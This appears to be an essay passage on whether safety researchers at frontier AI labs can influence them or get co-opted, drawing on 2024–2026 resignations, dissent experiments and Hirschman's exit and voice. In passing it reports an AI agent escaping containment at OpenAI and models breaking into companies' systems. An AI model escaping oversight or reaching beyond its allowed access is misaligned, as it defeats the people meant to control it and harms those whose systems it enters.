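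In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Three of Anthropic's current safety researchers publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also said that current risks were low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

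Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote a longer post in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said they carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. Joe Benton, the third researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Hubinger had thanked both Marks and Benton for comments on his memo the year before. They had discussed the subject with him inside the company long before they discussed it in public.

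All three kept their jobs, which counts against the idea that safety researchers must choose between speaking candidly and staying employed. But it doesn't answer Nanda, who had never expected anyone to be fired. Outsiders wouldn't know if Anthropic's leaders trusted the three a little less afterwards. The outcome was also least surprising at Anthropic. In 2025, Soares had already named Hubinger as someone who could say such things and keep working there. At Google, Shah and Dragan also spoke out that month, but their essay was mainly about OpenAI's model.

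Politicians responded to the statements within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg said the support of current staff was one of the things that set this episode apart from earlier resignations. But he attributed much of the reaction to timing, since polls already showed large majorities against new data centres near people's homes. He also warned that an opinion can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. The Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed people, so it is impossible to say how much the three researchers contributed to the reaction.

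It's harder still to find an effect on the labs themselves. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that their chief executives called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post, though Amodei had signed the July statement well before then. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training but were reportedly also working on more powerful models. Soares and Ngo were right that insiders could help to change what politicians were willing to say, but September provided little evidence that this changes what a lab does.

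### Experiments on dissent

Nanda's advice to earn trust first and Ngo's advice to speak honestly from the start resemble two old traditions in social psychology. Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that members of a group build up "idiosyncrasy credit" by being competent and following its norms, and use it up when they deviate. He tested this in *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence* (1960) with a dozen groups, each made up of four engineering students and a confederate who was secretly working for the experimenter.

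Over 15 rounds, the groups tried to choose the most profitable row in a table of gains and losses. The confederate's suggestion was right in all but four rounds. In some groups, he broke the agreed procedures from the beginning, for instance by speaking out of turn or questioning majority rule. In others, he did so only later or not at all. The groups followed his suggestions more often as he kept being right, but he had less influence in groups where he broke the rules early than in those where he conformed at first.

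Serge Moscovici thought that a minority could win people over without such credit, as long as it was consistent. In a 1969 experiment, he, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed 36 blue slides to groups of four real participants and two confederates, and asked everyone to name the colour aloud. When the confederates called every slide green, the participants said "green" in 8.4% of their answers, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the confederates were less consistent, calling only 24 of the slides green, the figure fell to 1.25%. In groups without confederates, it was 0.25%.

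In 1982, Robert Bray and colleagues compared the two strategies and found that both gave a minority some influence, but that Hollander's worked better in all-male groups. A 1994 meta-analysis of 97 studies by Wendy Wood and colleagues also found that consistent minorities were especially influential. However, people were less willing to agree with the minority openly, and the effect was strongest on opinions they gave in private and on matters only indirectly related to the minority's argument.

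Both lines of research fit a lab imperfectly. Hollander's students soon found out whether the confederate had been right, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on a warning about extinction. The confederate also broke only rules of procedure and never threatened the students' income. Moscovici's participants were strangers judging colours, with no manager among them and nothing to lose by changing their minds. Carsten De Dreu and Michael West (2001) studied work teams, a setting closer to a company, and found that dissent was associated with more innovation only when team members participated heavily in decisions. Safety staff at a lab only advise on launches.

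Wood's finding about private opinion may be the most useful of these results for a lab, since a chief executive could privately come to agree with a safety researcher and still launch on schedule. If Marks is right about Anthropic's senior staff, something like this has already happened there.

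## Telling influence from co-optation, and deciding whether to leave

When managers agree with a safety researcher's concerns in private but launch anyway, the researcher can't easily tell whether the lab is slowly changing or only the researcher is. Accounts from former staff can help, because many describe what they asked for and what they got. OpenAI has the longest record of such accounts.

### Three departures from OpenAI

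Jan Leike had about as much standing as a safety researcher can have. He was OpenAI's head of alignment (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*) and led its Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised them 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

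Leike wanted that computing power, and he wanted OpenAI to stop putting products ahead of safety. He resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, according to Lawfare. Sam Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Leike's credibility had won him a public commitment, but he had no way to enforce it, because the promise had no yearly schedule and OpenAI could always have said that the rest was still to come.

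Daniel Kokotajlo had far less standing. He joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on governance, and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed.

Kokotajlo had more effect when he left. OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he put the shares at about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms that May, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to talk, but the change also owed much to the press, and it didn't slow OpenAI down.

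David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, and said its culture was broken. He wanted the rigour expected of a nuclear plant, and thought OpenAI moved too quickly from launch to launch to leave enough room for it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that finding problems and then improving the guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", which he thought would grow as the systems do.

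OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures. It had just paused training to repair its containment, but only after an agent had escaped. Robinson was objecting to this habit of fixing safety measures after they fail.

Two other well-known departures were less confrontational. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI, left in 2024 for more independence and freedom to publish, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Fortune (2025) covered the departure of Steven Adler, who called the race to AGI a very risky gamble.

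### Departures from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Josh Engels had done much of what Nanda recommends. He was the second author of the paper on Gemini's probes, and DeepMind used the paper's findings in a live safeguard. In August 2026 he left the AGI safety team for the evaluation group METR. He said he had enjoyed the job and had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告：AI风险太高，我们可能没时间了* (2026). But he thought the chance of AI doing enormous harm within five years was frighteningly high, and that nobody yet knew how to keep AI safe once it helps build its successors. A better probe doesn't remove that worry, so his departure doesn't show that his work at DeepMind had failed. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai also left DeepMind, warning that progress may be outpacing alignment research.

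Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR at about the same time. He had already left when he called Jacob Coxon's account broadly accurate, so of the three researchers who backed Coxon, only Hubinger and Marks still had jobs at Anthropic to lose. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every lab to underinvest in safety, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible. He doesn't complain that Anthropic ignored him. According to IT之家, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the level its own staff have. A researcher who leaves for an evaluator may therefore give up less knowledge than before.

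Coxon had worked on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, rather than on safety, so his resignation is weak evidence about how much influence safety staff have. His comparison of the two companies is more useful. Nolan reported that he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". If that's right, safety researchers at Anthropic have little left to explain to their colleagues, and more accurate warnings won't change much.

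Alex Turner's case comes closest to testing whether credibility can sway a strategic decision. While at Google DeepMind, Turner tried to stop Google from signing a deal with the Pentagon. He sought help from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini. Turner wrote in Transformer that Dean's departure would have been a disaster for the company. He recalls that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed a petition asking Dean to fight, and that Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon.

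Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to resign. Google signed a contract whose restrictions Turner considered even weaker than OpenAI's, and he quit, as he explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Dean left later, though nothing public connects his departure to the deal. The dispute was about military use, and one about launch safety might have gone differently. Still, Turner's effort failed even though he had found an ally more credible than almost any safety researcher could hope to be.

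### How co-optation works

In 1949, the sociologist Philip Selznick described co-optation as a way for an organisation to absorb people who might otherwise threaten it. This can happen in an AI lab without anyone planning it. Former staff mostly describe ordinary pressures on well-meaning people.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in late summer 2026, gives the most detailed account of motivated reasoning. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) starts from the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises that keep it there. Thinking better of the rivals would weaken that justification, so people have a reason to keep distrusting them. Zarkesh had doubts about this reasoning while he worked there, but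 he says he didn't see how motivated his own was until he left.

There are reasons to discount his account somewhat too. He wasn't on the safety staff, and having given up a job at Anthropic, he has a motive to conclude that leaving was right. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that his later conversations with people across the industry made him surer of it. The same kind of self-deception also happens outside companies. Yoshua Bengio, a professor and deep learning pioneer, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down his colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

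Fatalism is harder to spot. Coxon told Time that his colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and decided that "the best thing they can do is put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Benton's former colleagues felt similarly trapped, believing that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Nanda advises most safety researchers to build good safeguards and leave the persuading to a few senior people. A fatalist would do much the same work, so you can't tell from the work alone whether a researcher is following Nanda's advice or has become fatalistic.

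Pay can also create a conflict of interest, because labs give their staff shares. In September Nolan reported that Anthropic might list on the stock market at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, decided to accept shares for the time being. A commenter on his announcement objected that someone who may have to judge a model unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but he also valued the security and the money he could give away.

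Another Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected their judgement compared with their friendships at work, their high-status job and their fear of hurting people's feelings. Somebody else pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. One commenter thought shares might help a researcher inside the company, who could tell colleagues that a costly safety measure would hurt the researcher's finances as well as theirs.

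### Whether safety work can cost a lab anything

Thane Ruthenis, writing on LessWrong in early 2026, focused more on how a lab behaves as a whole than on individuals. He accepted that safety staff are often sincere and that their work influences the lab's products. But he claimed that whenever safety seriously conflicts with a lab's power or its ability to advance AI, the lab distorts or drops the safety work, and the staff either find a justification or leave. He cited OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team as one example. Most safety work never leads to such a conflict, so people can spend years at a lab with good reason to feel they are making it more responsible, without learning anything about what it would do in one.

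A commenter who does safety work at a lab agreed with much of this but thought Ruthenis had misjudged which concessions are hard for a lab to make. In the commenter's view, researchers who build more capable models hate it when a safety review delays a release. They mind much less about giving up 5% of the computing power, which would be an enormous amount for safety research, and less still about a safety team doing good work out of their way. Both sides can therefore gain if the safety team gets computing power and doesn't delay releases. Another commenter answered that a safety team that never delays anything is an easy way for the lab to protect its reputation. The trade may well produce valuable research, but it doesn't show what the lab would do when the only safe course is to wait.

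Ruthenis asked for counterexamples and could think of only one, Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, which he didn't expect to last. Anthropic went to court over it and is still a frontier lab. OpenAI gave up training time in its 2026 pauses. Zarkesh, a critic of Anthropic, credits it with delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. These cases count against the claim that safety always loses. However, the delays came after models had broken into real companies' systems and while both labs were preparing to go public, so a lab that cared only about its own position might have slowed down too.

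### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

In his October letter, Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He said he wasn't judging those who stayed, and granted that they had real reasons, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected both the argument that America must get there before China and each company's belief that it must beat the others, because none of them was ready to build such systems safely. Like Nanda and Shah, he was recruiting. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and needed staff.

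Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had answered this argument in July 2025. He told Wiblin that many people in AI don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries left, progress would slow only slightly, and the remaining developers would take the money and much of the talent. He also argued that a safety-minded lab can develop cheap protections that other labs copy, compete for staff by being more responsible, and tell the world what its models can do. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a very large financial stake in this being true.

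His view of the rivals now looks less secure. Nolan reports that by September, more than 1,300 lab employees had signed the July statement asking for tools to slow AI down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they want to slow down. But OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan.

Karnofsky compares his approach to campaigns that persuaded companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. He says the campaigns worked because the change was cheap for the companies and helped the animals a good deal. Like Ruthenis, he expects labs to adopt safety measures that demand little of them, but the two disagree about how much those measures can improve safety. Karnofsky's case for staying is strong if undemanding monitoring and alignment methods are nearly enough. But if safety depends on stopping at the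 right moment, these measures could make everyone more comfortable with continuing.

Carlsmith's view of the danger is closer to Bengio's. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote that companies like it had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow anyone to build superintelligence yet. He still guessed that the world was better off with Anthropic than without it. He also thought a person could do good inside a harmful organisation, so he could take the job without being sure about Anthropic. But he was wary of any argument for joining that relied on the company making a crippling commercial sacrifice.

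### Voice, exit and what departures can show

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can use voice, by complaining and trying to change it, or exit, by leaving. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen to people they might lose. But those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

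This makes departures hard to interpret. If the most worried researchers leave a lab, those who remain will on average think better of it, even if the lab hasn't changed. The picture will therefore be too positive if you ask only current staff and too negative if you ask only former staff. A count of safety departures also means little without the turnover rate for everyone else. The safety researcher who answered Ruthenis pointed out that OpenAI's turnover had been high in general.

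Specific claims are better evidence than a decision to leave. Other people could check Leike's complaint about computing power and read the agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril". Landymore found the letter painfully short of specifics. Outsiders can learn from it that Sharma was troubled, but little about what Anthropic had done.

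Hirschman also noticed that some exits are incomplete, because people who leave an organization can still be affected by what it does. Someone who leaves an AI lab still has to live with whatever it builds, so former staff have a reason to keep using their voice, as Engels and Benton are trying to do at METR.

He was also interested in American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. James Thomson, a former White House aide, described how they kept quiet about one decision to stay effective for the next. Those who did object could become licensed dissenters, whose opposition everyone expected and therefore discounted. Nanda's calibrated warnings offer some protection against being discounted, since an adviser who often says that things are fine is harder to ignore. But they don't stop a researcher from keeping quiet to save credibility for the decision that matters, and never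 finding one that seems important enough.

### Checks for staying or leaving

A researcher who wants to know whether this is happening can try to name a major sacrifice that the lab made because its safety staff asked for it. Delay is a better measure of sacrifice than money or computing power, for the reason the commenter gave Ruthenis. It is harder to work out whether the lab would have done the same thing anyway. Anthropic's postponed training run was certainly a major sacrifice, but outsiders don't know who persuaded whom, while someone in the relevant meetings might. If every example after two years is a filter or a dataset, the researcher has influence over safeguards but probably not over strategy. That may be a good reason to stay for someone who joined to build safeguards.

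Writing down some limits before joining also helps. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely in his own name. If he found that he did not have that freedom in practice, he would treat it as a strong reason to leave. Limits on the lab's own conduct are harder to set. Karnofsky has said that he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. This is sensible, but a person could keep making that judgement in the lab's favour indefinitely.

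A written record is useful mainly because people's standards shift in small steps. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Few people would have accepted that last position at the start. Someone who had left a dated note of their standards with a friend outside the company could at least see how far they had shifted, and ask whether they had changed their mind because of new evidence or only because of new colleagues.

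Safety staff also have to be able to afford to leave. Carlsmith plans to arrange his life so that he could comfortably quit or have his shares lose their value. His critics would prefer safety staff to refuse shares. One Anthropic employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, which reduces the personal temptation, although a donor may also want the donation to be worth more. Kokotajlo could refuse OpenAI's terms only because he was prepared to lose most of what his family had.

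Temperament may matter as much as any of this. The safety researcher who replied to Ruthenis thought that people who struggle to disagree with a lab while working there shouldn't work there, and that anyone who does work there needs firm views of their own and some resistance to social pressure. This advice matters most at a lab where few colleagues take the risks seriously. But people are poor judges of their own independence, and Zarkesh didn't notice his own bias even while he was questioning the company. He now urges his former colleagues to spend more time talking to people who work elsewhere, as Carlsmith planned to do when he joined.
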